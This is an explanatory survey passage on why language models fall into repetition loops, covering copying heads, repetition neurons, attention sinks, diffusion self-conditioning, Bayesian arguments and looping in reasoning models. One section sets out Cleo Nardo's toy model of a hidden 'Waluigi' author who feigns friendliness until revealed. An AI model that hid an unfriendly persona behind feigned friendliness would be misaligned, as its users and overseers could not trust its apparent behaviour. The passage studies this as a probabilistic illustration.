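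For each spontaneous loop, the researchers then wrote a second prompt containing only two copies of the loop unit. These prompts always produced the same loop as the originals, so any difference inside the network had to come from how the loop began.

In spontaneous loops, the model assigned high probabilities to the loop's tokens from the first repetition. In prompted loops, the probabilities started much lower, rose steeply around the second repetition, and then converged with those in the spontaneous loops. The early difference is partly due to the experiment's design. Greedy decoding had selected every token of the spontaneous loops as the most probable continuation of the original text, whereas the prompted loops began with the same words out of context.

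Mahaut and Franzon then estimated each attention head's contribution by converting its output into vocabulary scores. They compared the score of the loop's next token with that of the most probable token outside the loop. In spontaneous loops, most heads slightly favoured the loop's token, and none clearly favoured the alternative. In prompted loops, a few heads strongly favoured the loop's token, most made almost no difference, and some favoured the alternative. The heads favouring the alternative grew in number and strength with each repetition. One head in layer 8 favoured the loop's token in spontaneous loops and the alternative in prompted ones.

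Two other heads, in layers 4 and 9, supported both kinds of loop. In spontaneous loops, they abruptly became fully active only at the second repetition. By then the context contained two identical sequences, so the model's own repeated output may have activated the copying heads. These heads could then sustain a loop that something else had started.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* draws a similar distinction, describing natural repetition as a fallback that emerges very early in training and has no dedicated circuit. Attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the loop continues even though nothing in the prompt calls for copying.

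Randomness also affected the two kinds of loop differently. When Mahaut and Franzon switched from greedy decoding to top-p sampling, the wording of spontaneous loops tended to change, but the output remained repetitive. Prompted loops barely changed when the prompt contained several copies, even at high values of p. Their test counted a text as repetitive if it contained a single repetition, so these results don't show how long the new loops lasted.

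In both studies, a few specialised heads produce much of the repetition when a prompt sets it up. The studies differ on what happens in the rest of the network. Toxicity implies that induction heads increasingly suppress the other heads, but Mahaut and Franzon found that opposition to prompted loops grew with each repetition. They also found that the shared head in layer 9 weakened after the second repetition in both kinds of loop, and the one in layer 4 weakened in spontaneous loops, although the probability of the loop stayed high. If induction heads had to dominate for a loop to last, their contribution should have kept growing.

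Differences in method may explain some of this. Wang and colleagues patched heads in an instruction-tuned model, while Mahaut and Franzon read the output of heads in models without instruction tuning and didn't switch any off. Mahaut and Franzon's scores show which token a head favours, but not whether the loop would have ended without that head. The division into two mechanisms was also less clear in their other models. The smallest relied on the same two heads in both conditions, and they ran the largest at reduced numerical precision. Neither study weakened the copying heads during a spontaneous loop, so neither tested whether such a loop depends on them once it has started.

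In speech recognition models, too, different parts of the network are involved in starting and continuing repetition. These models use cross-attention to read the audio and self-attention to read their own transcript. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that in one layer, the cross-attention output was strong at first and declined as repetition set in, while the self-attention output rose and stayed high. Intervening on cross-attention was effective, but intervening on self-attention was not. The paper suggests that repetition begins when the model loses its connection to the audio, and that self-attention then maintains it.

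### Neurons that respond to repetition

Attention heads find and copy the earlier text, but neurons also affect how strongly the network favours another copy. Hiraoka and Inui reported in 2024 that some neurons, which they called repetition neurons, are much more active during repetitive text than before it. They could change the probability of repeated tokens by changing these neurons' activity. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, repetition neurons in the middle layers tend to detect that a pattern is repeating, while those in the top layers make the model more likely to reproduce it.

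These neurons and the induction heads seem to be part of the same process. In later work that the survey describes, the neurons often came after induction heads in the computation and amplified their signal. That would help explain how a loop can stay very probable while the direct contribution of some copying heads declines.

Neurons that support loops may also support useful copying. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that repetition neurons affect a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and that the size of the effect depends on the layer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), an attempt to stop loops by editing very few neurons, reports that Doan and colleagues reduced repetition while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples by choosing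 which layers to change.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a layer's activity into a large number of more specific features. Yao and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Understanding the Repeat Curse*, and Wang and colleagues cite them for linking excessive repetition to particular features. Features and neurons describe the same activity in different ways, so these features don't necessarily point to a third mechanism alongside heads and neurons.

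Networks trained on proteins also complete repeats. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) traces how they identify and continue repeated stretches of amino acids, and connects this work to research on induction heads and repetition neurons. Many proteins contain repeats, so completing them is often the right prediction.

### A long run of a single token

Very long runs can instead make a model stop repeating. When users ask certain models to write one word over and over, the output eventually turns into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how a network recognises the beginning of a text.

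Many models give the first token far more attention than its content warrants. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. The sink is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one. When no token is relevant, the head can place its spare weight there with little effect on its output.

In LLaMA 2, some heads in the first attention layer attend more to other tokens than to the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so these heads can attend only to the token itself, which gives its vector a recognisable form that marks the start of the text. In the next layer, one or two neurons respond to this form by adding very large values to the vector. Later layers then give the position a great deal of attention. When Yona and colleagues switched these neurons off, the large values mostly disappeared.

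Attention computes a weighted average, and a weighted average of identical values equals that value, regardless of the weights or the number of values. The first layer therefore represents the thousandth "poem" in a row much like a single "poem" at the start of a text. The neurons respond as they would to a first token, and the repeated tokens also become attention sinks.

Yona and colleagues prove a limit result for the whole network. When any fixed text is followed by n copies of one token, the representation of the last copy approaches that of the token on its own as n grows. Attention shifts from the opening text to the copies, as it does from the question under Hu and colleagues' assumptions, so the instruction to repeat the word also loses influence. The theorem applies to networks in which position affects only the attention scores, and only within fixed bounds, as with rotary position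 embedding.

Repeated tokens can become sinks at lengths that fit into a real context. This took about 450 copies in LLaMA 1, 1,000 in LLaMA 2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some tokens, such as "Another" and "dust", never became sinks in LLaMA 2. In that model, different tokens that activate the same head could also produce a sink, so exact repetition isn't always necessary.

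Yona and colleagues then patched the network so that the responsible neuron treated later tokens as ordinary ones. In their examples, the patched model kept repeating the word for longer, as the user had asked. Scores on five standard tests changed by less than two points in the three models they checked.

A model that stops repeating one sequence can fall into repeating another. In one example, LLaMA 1 stopped repeating "poem" and began a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century. Within a few sentences, it was alternating between two statements about social change and industrial growth. Long runs of a single token have also led some models to output passages from their training data, for reasons that remain unclear.

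In the example of the page filled with zeros, the frozen window still gives the same probabilities at every step, but these results show that those probabilities need not favour another zero. If a model treats a long run of zeros as the beginning of a text, the next token is whatever tends to follow a single zero there. The theorem doesn't apply to GPT-3, which adds position information to the tokens' vectors and so can tell identical tokens apart.

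Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, extend the idea of a fading context to varied text. They prove that, under certain statistical assumptions, attention over a long enough context retains only overall statistics of the earlier text, not individual tokens. The prediction then depends only on the current token, so generation becomes a Markov chain of the kind Fu and colleagues studied. Loops are the cycles this chain tends to fall into.

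This theory looks only one token back, so it can't account for greedy loops such as the one about the South Crater, where "the" has two different successors. Its assumptions also largely rule out induction heads, which give a few positions much higher attention scores than the rest. To bound how quickly the individual tokens fade, Xu and Fang assume that attention scores have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the head weights most positions fairly evenly. Verbatim loops seem to depend on more selective attention, which their result doesn't describe.

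### Repetition without left-to-right writing

Some language models generate all positions in a text together instead of writing from left to right. A continuous diffusion model starts with random numbers for every position, refines them over many steps, and converts them into tokens only at the end. Any copies of a phrase appear in the output at the same time, so the usual form of self-reinforcement can't occur.

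Continuous diffusion language models still repeat themselves. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured repetition in texts that a family of these models, ELF, generated without a prompt. In the smallest model's texts, an average of 7.28 per cent of four-word sequences had already occurred in the same text. Nine in ten of its texts exceeded 1.92 per cent, a level that only one in twenty BBC news articles exceeds.

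The cause is a different form of feedback, called self-conditioning. At each step, the model estimates what the finished text will be and receives that estimate as an input to the next step. When Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of this input from zero to full and changed nothing else, repetition rose with it. A model they trained without self-conditioning produced almost no repetition, so attention within a single step doesn't seem enough to cause the problem.

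During refinement, repetition rises quickly and then levels off, which suggests that the estimates approach a stable state. Zhang and colleagues describe this state as a fixed point, at which the feedback returns the same estimate it received. Near this point, each step multiplies the remaining distance by a factor below one that differs between directions. If the factor is 0.9 in one direction and 0.5 in the others, then after 20 steps about 12 per cent of the distance remains in the slow direction and about a millionth in the rest. The estimates therefore eventually approach the fixed point along a single line. In ELF, texts whose estimates lay further along the measured line were more repetitive.

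One experiment tested whether the direction matters by generating 4,096 texts and calculating the average difference in feedback between the most and least repetitive quarters. Subtracting a fixed amount of this difference from the feedback at every step reduced the smallest model's repetition rate from 7.28 to 4.48 per cent, while a measure of grammar stayed about the same. The method also reduced repetition in LangFlow and Plaid, two diffusion models from outside the ELF family. Random directions didn't reliably reduce repetition.

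The comparison suggests that repetition can occur without left-to-right writing or an induction head that copies earlier output. In both kinds of model, the network's output returns as input and makes similar output more likely. Although both patterns are called attractors, a left-to-right loop can fill the rest of a text, while the repetition in ELF usually affects a small part of it. The single direction doesn't fully explain the repetition, since more than half of it remained after the correction, and a much stronger correction made it rise again.

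## Whether a good predictor should expect the pattern to continue

Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to whatever comes next in existing text. If a sentence that has occurred five times in a row usually occurs a sixth time, self-reinforcement is good prediction, because the sixth copy should get a high probability.

The argument for this view starts with the text that models learn from, some of which is highly repetitive, such as choruses, chants and computer logs. A sentence that has already repeated several times is evidence that the current text is of this kind. Each further copy adds to the evidence, so a good predictor should give the next copy a higher probability each time.

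### How fast the probability should rise

Suppose that one document in 10,000 is repetitive, and that a sentence in such a document is followed by a copy of itself with probability 0.95. Suppose also that in ordinary text this happens once in a million sentences. With these invented figures, the chance of a first repeat in a document of unknown type is about 1 in 10,400.

If a repeat then occurs, even by accident, Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the document is repetitive. It multiplies the old odds by the ratio between the two probabilities of a repeat:

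(1 / 9,999) × (0.95 / 0.000001) ≈ 95

Odds of 95 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.99. Multiplying that by 0.95 gives a probability of about 0.94 for the next copy, so one accidental repeat has raised the chance of another from 1 in 10,400 to about 94 per cent.

The result doesn't depend much on how common repetitive documents are, because each further copy multiplies the odds that the document is repetitive by 950,000. If only one document in a million were repetitive, the chance of another copy would be 46 per cent after the first repeat and 95 per cent after the second. The chance that ordinary text repeats a phrase matters more. People often repeat short phrases for emphasis, so one in a thousand may be more realistic for short phrases. The first repeat then raises the chance of another copy to only 8 per cent, but the second raises it to 94 per cent.

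In this example the probability never exceeds 0.95, whereas the measured curves mostly keep rising. That rise could be justified, because a predictor that doesn't know how persistent a repetitive document is should treat a long run as evidence of high persistence. If every rate of repetition between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the chance of leaving the pattern after r repeats is 1/(r + 2). After 200 copies (199 repeats), that is 1 in 201. Some of the models that Chen and Wang measured have a higher chance of leaving than this, and others a lower one. Even Qwen3's 1 in 6,300 could be correct if the training text contained enough very long runs, but not knowing the rate isn't enough to justify it.

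### The most probable text is not a typical one

In an online discussion from the early years of GPT-3, the essayist Gwern called the repetition trap strange and troubling. Searching for the most probable text leads to repetition no matter how far ahead the search looks, which makes it hard to say what the probabilities mean. Gwern also doubted that people would predict continued repetition as the model does, because they would assume that such gibberish must stop at some point.

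A critic replied that after seeing a phrase three times, they would guess the same phrase again. A person can be sure that a run will end and still expect one more copy, and this expectation should grow as the run gets longer.

The critic's distinction matters for greedy decoding. If each copy has a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, a run has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting for another hundred copies, but one more copy is always the most likely continuation. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely continuation, so it repeats the pattern without end, even though the model's probabilities are correct and make such a long run very unlikely.

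Searching for the most probable whole text doesn't prevent repetition. Suppose an ordinary sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2. Any particular sequence of ten such sentences then has a probability of about 10^-140, while ten more copies of the last sentence have a probability of about 6 in 100,000. The loop is far more probable, even though repetitive documents are rare, because ordinary documents divide their probability among a vast number of different texts. With these figures, a search that scores the whole output would choose the first misstep into repetition, not avoid it as another participant suggested.

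If a model's probabilities matched its training text exactly, pure sampling would produce repetitive documents as often as they occur in that text, with runs of the same length. More frequent loops need another cause, such as a sampler that favours probable tokens, errors in the model's probabilities, or a prompt unlike the training text.

One participant in the discussion argued that the repetitive opening is an error, since a human writer would not have produced it, but that continuing it is a sound prediction once it exists. Repetition is also unusual among errors because it has an obvious continuation, while most other strange texts give a model little basis for predicting what comes next. On this account, larger models should make the initial error less often than smaller ones but be just as likely to continue a repetition that has already started.

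Gwern saw little improvement as models got larger, but Li and colleagues found that repetition under greedy decoding in the OPT family fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters. It fell much more slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Gwern also pointed out that image generators and diffusion models for text seemed free of the problem, but Zhang and colleagues have since found repetition in continuous diffusion language models.

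Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, asked 100 participants to read passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, one word at a time. Each passage appeared two to four times in a row. About every 13 words, the participants saw the last ten words and typed the next one. Their accuracy improved modestly with each repetition, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after seeing a passage once. In one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy across words was 0.87 on the first reading, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

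The participants knew that the passages would repeat, so their errors probably came more from poor memory than from doubt that the repetition would continue. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) also gives near-perfect memory for earlier words as a reason why models' predictions differ from people's. When Vaidya and colleagues gave the attention heads in one middle layer of GPT-2 a bias that fades with distance, the model's accuracy on repeated passages fell closer to the human level, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that people are right to expect less repetition.

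### What models learn from repetition in their data

Repetition in the training text affects how much a model repeats itself. Li and colleagues sorted the texts in each of five collections by repetitiveness, split each collection into six parts of equal word count, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate an earlier one. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text. This excess doesn't prove that the models' probabilities were wrong, because the output came from greedy decoding.

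Repetition dropout is a training method designed to test whether repetition in the training data causes repetition in generated text. During training, it randomly blocks attention to word sequences that occur more than once in a text, so the model has to predict the next word without them. Nothing is blocked during generation. On Wikitext-103, with a dropout rate of 0.6, rep-2 (the share of two-word sequences that are repeats) fell from 47 to 10 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent in human text. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 38 per cent.

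The treated model was also worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty, rose from 22.0 to 28.3, but only to 23.5 with random blocking. As the argument from good prediction implies, a model that makes less use of repetition loses useful information.

Much of that information concerns a text's subject. In 300 repeated word pairs, Li and colleagues found that about half had a grammatical function, a quarter concerned the subject, and a quarter were set expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence clearly lowered the probability of the subject words but hardly affected the others. A model that learns to reuse a general's name in an article about the general has learned a real pattern in writing, and the same tendency can help sustain a loop.

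Repetition after instruction tuning also varies with how repetitive the tuning data is. Before tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a rep-2 of 48 per cent. Tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced this to 15 per cent, while tuning on a more repetitive set built from Wikitext-103 raised it to 54 per cent. The two sets differ in other ways too, but the result shows that instruction tuning doesn't by itself prevent repetition.

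A different explanation is that models learn to repeat before they learn when not to. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) build on earlier evidence that neural networks learn simple, widely applicable patterns first. Copying a word from the context may be one of these patterns. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 passages from Wikitext-103 and tested it on unseen human text. Early in training, its top prediction was a token already in the context at about 90 per cent of positions.

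The share of repeated tokens among the model's choices fell with further training, but the error on held-out text started rising after 1,500 steps, when developers would normally stop. At that point, the model still chose repeated tokens far more often than they appeared in the human text. Much longer training brought the repetition rate in generated text close to the human rate, but made the continuations incoherent.

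If this is right, some repetition comes from incomplete learning rather than good prediction. But a model's top choice is a poor test of whether its probabilities are correct. The top choice is often a common word such as "the", which has nearly always occurred already, so even a perfect predictor's top choice would be a repeated word more often than the actual next word is. To show an error in the probabilities, Guan and Huang would have to compare the total probability that the model gives to repeated words with how often those words occur.

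Their other experiment is more troublesome for the three-step argument. They trained GPT-2 on three sets of 20,000 examples and had each model continue 50-token openings with greedy decoding:

| Training examples | Texts that fell into a loop |
|---|---|
| Original passages from Wikitext-103 | 60% |
| Thirty sentences chosen at random | 96% |
| Thirty random sentences, with almost no shared words among any five neighbours | 2% |

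The second set contained hardly any runs of the same sentence, because randomly chosen neighbours are almost never identical, yet the model trained on it produced the most loops. Models evidently don't need repetitive documents to learn to loop. Guan and Huang suggest that the model learned a false long-range pattern of repetition from the common words that unrelated sentences share.

Greedy decoding could also explain the repetition. If each sentence is independent of the one before it, the same sentence may be the most probable every time, and greedy decoding will repeat it without any self-reinforcement. Training on the third set makes this less likely because the model learns to avoid recent words. All these models were small, and Guan and Huang warn that much larger ones may behave differently.

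### When the evidence is the model's own output

The three-step argument treats the copies in the context as evidence about a text that someone else is writing, but during generation the copies come from the model and its sampler. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

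In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, without information about where the prize was, correctly learns that the expert's chosen box always contains the prize. When the model itself picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

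The correct calculation depends on who acted. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome, then:

- For someone else's action, P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- For the model's own action, P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose without knowing θ. Such an action provides no evidence about θ, so its factor, P(a | θ), drops out, but the outcome still counts as evidence.

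Ortega and colleagues also show how the mistake can cause repeated behaviour. In a game with five slot machines, an expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. When the model plays a machine and treats the choice as an expert's, the odds that the machine is the best rise sixfold. If the machine then fails to pay out, the odds fall only threefold, so each losing play doubles the odds that the machine is the best.

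In one printed run, the model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best. In another it settled mostly on machine 2, and in a third it found machine 1. When the researchers removed the evidence from the model's own choices, the model explored more in all three runs and ended up playing mainly machine 1.

The same correction changes the result in the example of the repetitive document. If a user typed the repeated sentence, a 94 per cent chance of another copy is right. If the sampler produced it by accident, the odds that the user wants a repetitive document should stay at 1 to 9,999, and the chance of another copy should stay near 1 in 10,400.

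This objection applies only if the model can be wrong about some fact outside its output. A user's request for a summary determines what kind of text the output should be, and an accidental repeat doesn't change that. When a model writes freely with no such purpose, there is no outside author for it to be wrong about, and a perfect predictor under pure sampling still reproduces the statistics of its training text.

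Ortega and colleagues note that the mistake has little effect when other evidence makes the hidden fact clear. A precise prompt may therefore help, but in the example it can't help for long. Even if the prompt lowers the prior chance of a repetitive document to one in a trillion, the probability of another copy is about 45 per cent after two repeats and 95 per cent after three.

Training a model only to predict doesn't teach it to separate its own words from other people's. Every token in its training context came from the text it was learning to predict, so treating all of them as evidence gave the best predictions. The usual architecture also processes every token the same way, whoever wrote it. Ortega and colleagues argue that a token the model generates should count as a different symbol from the same token written by someone else. For three tokens with two possible values each, this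 raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64, and a model would need training on both versions.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that more of the same training doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect predictor would make the mistake. In one example, a model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model may then treat the name as a fact in later predictions, because it is now in the context.

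Training a model on its own outputs can help correct its expectations. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and a padlock that opens when 15 switches match a code. Ten positions of the code were always the same, and five changed from game to game. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it came to expect success once it had set the switches. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failures labelled. A measure of the gap between expected and actual success fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

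The model's success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. It had learned not to treat its own moves as proof that it had the code, which it still lacked. Similar training might stop a language model from treating an accidental repeat as intended without teaching it what to write instead.

The benefit depends on the labels. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model will confirm its own biases if developers add its unlabelled output to its training text. They propose letting the model act and then training it on what an expert would have done next. For a loop, this would mean training the model on how a competent writer continues after an accidental repeat. A fixed collection of human text doesn't contain such examples, because the writers never had to continue the model's mistakes.

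Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may already reduce such delusions in chat models, but their experiments didn't include a language model. Any improvement may also be limited to familiar situations. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* mentions a theory that unusual conversations push trained models back into "base model mode", where they repeat patterns and produce gibberish.

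### Two hidden authors

A toy model by Cleo Nardo shows how an inference about a hidden author can become irreversible. The vocabulary includes a friendly token, F, and an unfriendly one, U. The two possible authors are named after the video-game character Luigi and his villainous counterpart, Waluigi. Luigi has a prior probability of 0.9 and always writes F. Waluigi has a prior probability of 0.1. Until a U appears in the context, he pretends to be friendly, writing F with probability 0.9 and U with probability 0.1. After that, he writes only U.

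At the start, the chance of a U is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Each F makes Luigi more likely. After ten Fs, the probability of Waluigi is 3.7 per cent and the chance of a U is 0.37 per cent. A single U rules Luigi out. Every token after that is also a U, so the context always contains evidence against Luigi.

Nardo concludes that generation ends in a page of Us from any starting point, but this is true only because old tokens drop out of the window. If the context kept every token, a long run of Fs would make it almost certain that Luigi was the author, and the chance of ever seeing a U would be 10 per cent, Waluigi's prior. Once a ten-token window is full of Fs, it can't hold any more evidence for Luigi, so the chance of a U stays at 0.37 per cent at each step. The first U then arrives after about 270 tokens on average, or about 17,500 with a window of 50. As Robert_AIZI noted, a permanent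 token identifying Luigi at the start of the window would make the page of Fs stable as well.

Korbak's remark about the softmax was about this toy model, and he argued that a Waluigi can always switch back to a Luigi. Nardo's reply about a temperature of zero is a problem here, because F is always the more probable token until a U appears. At temperature zero, a page of Fs therefore never changes either, and the model never produces the U that would reveal a Waluigi.

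A small change to the toy model shows how much Korbak's objection matters. Suppose Luigi writes U once in a thousand tokens, and Waluigi, after revealing himself, still writes F once in a hundred. If the first token is U, the odds are now only 11 to 1 in favour of Waluigi, so Luigi remains possible. A second U raises the odds to 11,000 to 1. Each later U multiplies them by 990, while each F divides them by about 100. After ten Us, it takes about 14 Fs in a row to make Luigi and Waluigi equally likely again. Until near the end of that run, each F has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing.

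## How a loop starts

A loop ruins a text only if generation falls into it and then stays there. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, treat these as two separate risks. Loop entry is the chance that generation reaches a loop at all within a given length, and loop persistence is the chance of staying in the loop from one step to the next. If a loop must last for ℓ steps before it counts as a failure, their bound is

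P(failure) ≤ R · ρ^ℓ

where R is the entry risk and ρ is the highest persistence at any point in the loop.

Halving R, the share of texts that enter a loop, halves the bound, but a small drop in the persistence ρ can reduce it much more because the bound includes a factor of ρ for every step. If a fifth of all texts enter a loop and 50 steps make a failure, the bound is 12 per cent with a persistence of 0.99 and 1.5 per cent with 0.95. The formula covers only the first loop a text enters. A text that leaves one loop can fall into another, and each entry is a new chance of failure, so R should be the expected number of entries per text.

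Whether a loop starts can depend on very few tokens. Lee and colleagues had a Llama model continue 50-token openings from Wikipedia and counted a continuation as a failure if one short phrase made up most of it. They then went back to the point where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. The failure rate fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent under top-p sampling at 0.9, although part of the second drop may come from sampling the continuation again.

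### Loops in mathematical reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are especially prone to loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open ones on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. A response counted as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred in it at least 20 times. The table gives the percentage of looping responses at temperature 0, and the percentage under a stricter criterion of 60 occurrences:

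| Model | 20 occurrences | 60 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 | 72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 | 41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 | 22 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 | 41 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 | 27 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 | 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43 | 41 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45 | 42 |

All nine models looped at low temperature, and within each family the smaller ones looped more. The two OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning they were trained on reasoning it had written. The smaller student looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, its teacher, looped in 4 per cent. Pipis and colleagues argue that a student with exactly its teacher's probabilities would loop no more than the teacher, so the gap must come from errors in learning. The student's errors don't explain the teacher's own loops, and greedy decoding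 can cause loops even when a model's probabilities are correct.

The two columns also give a rough estimate of how often loops persist. About 95 per cent of the smallest Qwen model's looping responses reached 60 occurrences, compared with about 59 per cent for the largest. The larger model seems to enter fewer loops and to leave a larger share of them. The estimate is rough because a response may run out of tokens before the sixtieth occurrence if the loop starts late or has a long loop unit.

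Pipis and colleagues found that, at temperature 0, most models looped much more on hard problems than on easy ones. They compared the five easiest and five hardest problems from each of the four contest papers, judging difficulty by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. The exception was the Phi-4 family, whose models often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They got as far as presenting an answer more often on easy problems.

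Instruction-tuned models without long reasoning generally looped less than their reasoning counterparts, and some hardly looped at all. Chains of thought contain much restating, checking and restarting, so a model trained on them learns many ways of returning to earlier material. Light reinforcement learning made little difference, judging by the two Phi-4 models, only one of which (the "plus" version) had received it.

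### One text, two continuations

A student might loop more than its teacher only because the text it has already written leaves it in a worse position. Pipis and colleagues checked this by giving both models the same unfinished text. In one problem, someone groups the letters A to L at random into six pairs, writes each pair alphabetically as a two-letter word, and lists the words in alphabetical order. The question is how likely the last word is to contain G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly set out the count of possible pairings, but then kept restating that each word's letters are in alphabetical order.

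The researchers cut the text where the final loop began and had each model continue it five times with greedy decoding, since repeated runs can differ slightly. The student looped every time, while the teacher never looped and found most of the ideas needed, although one of its two distinct solutions missed a case. The researchers also sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each contained a useful new idea. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 for the teacher and 8 for the student.

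A second problem was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student made a mistake that implied a final digit of 0, detected the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. When the teacher continued from the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five greedy continuations. The student repeated the same steps two or three more times before it detected the mistake.

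Later in the same text, the student got stuck listing the same sums of three digits. When the teacher took over from there, it also looped in all five greedy continuations. At temperature 0.7, it made progress in 34 of 50 continuations, compared with 10 for the student. These are only two problems, but they show the difference between entering a loop and staying in one. The teacher was much better at avoiding a loop, yet under greedy decoding it kept looping once its context contained enough of the student's repetition.

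### A hard step next to an easy one

To study how learning errors cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task. A start point leads to a hub, and five paths run from the hub to five endpoints, one of which is the goal. The labels change in every example. Each training text is a walk. At each point, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 or jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding.

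The only hard decision is at the hub, where the model has to work out which path ends at the goal. Everywhere else there is a single way forward. Bachmann and Nagarajan had already found that transformers trained to predict the next step fail to learn this choice. A model that can't distinguish the five paths does best in training by dividing the 0.7 equally among them, which gives each path 0.14. Jumping back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3, so it becomes the most probable move. Greedy decoding therefore goes from the start to the hub, back to the start, and to the hub again.

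The general rule is short. If the easy move has probability p in the training text and the model confuses the right move with others, so that there are n candidates in all, the best it can do is:

- easy move: p
- each hard move: (1 − p) / n

The easy move wins once n is greater than (1 − p)/p. With these numbers, three paths would be enough.

The trained transformers behaved much as this calculation predicts. In one version they overestimated the probability of the jump at the hub, giving it 0.35 on average. After going back and forth for a while, they usually chose a path more or less at random, so they reached the goal about as often as guessing would. On shorter paths, where the choice is easier to learn, the loops were brief and accuracy was almost perfect.

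Raising the temperature shortened the loops without correcting the probabilities. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 105.5 in length, compared with 24.8 for a perfect learner. OpenThinker3 behaves similarly on real problems. It rarely loops at high temperature, but its responses are still longer than its teacher's.

In a chain of thought, the hard step might be finding the next idea in a proof, and the easy step might be restating something already established. This fits the higher loop rates on hard problems and in small models. It also fits the Phi-4 loops if the hard step there is ending the response.

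Another experiment with the same task separates what starts a loop from what sustains it. In the original models, the probability of jumping back stayed about level or drifted down over repeated visits to the hub, so the models could eventually leave. Pipis and colleagues then replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only goes back and forth between the start and the hub. This hardly changed how walks began, but after several visits the probability of another jump climbed towards 1, and greedy accuracy in the version without exploration fell from chance level to almost zero. The model entered the loop because of a hard decision and stayed there because of a tiny share of repetitive training text. The effect of that text matches the earlier inference about repetitive documents, with endless walks in place of the documents.

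### Making the same wrong choice again

Loops also appeared when no decision was hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the walk chooses one of the five paths at random whenever it reaches the hub, so the correct probability of each is 0.2, and it returns to the start if it arrives at a wrong endpoint. The trained model's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. On consecutive visits to the hub, the model gave the same path the highest probability 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent if the errors on each visit were unrelated. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing the same path.

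This result alone is weak evidence that learning errors cause the loop. With five exactly equal probabilities, a greedy decoder that breaks ties in a fixed order would also take the same path every time. Pipis and colleagues got stronger evidence from a variation in which they lowered the probability of paths that a training walk had already tried, by 0.05 in one version and 0.1 in another. A perfect learner under greedy decoding would never return to a path that had failed. The trained models still favoured the same path on 77 and 62 per cent of consecutive visits, respectively, although they looped less and nearly always reached the goal.

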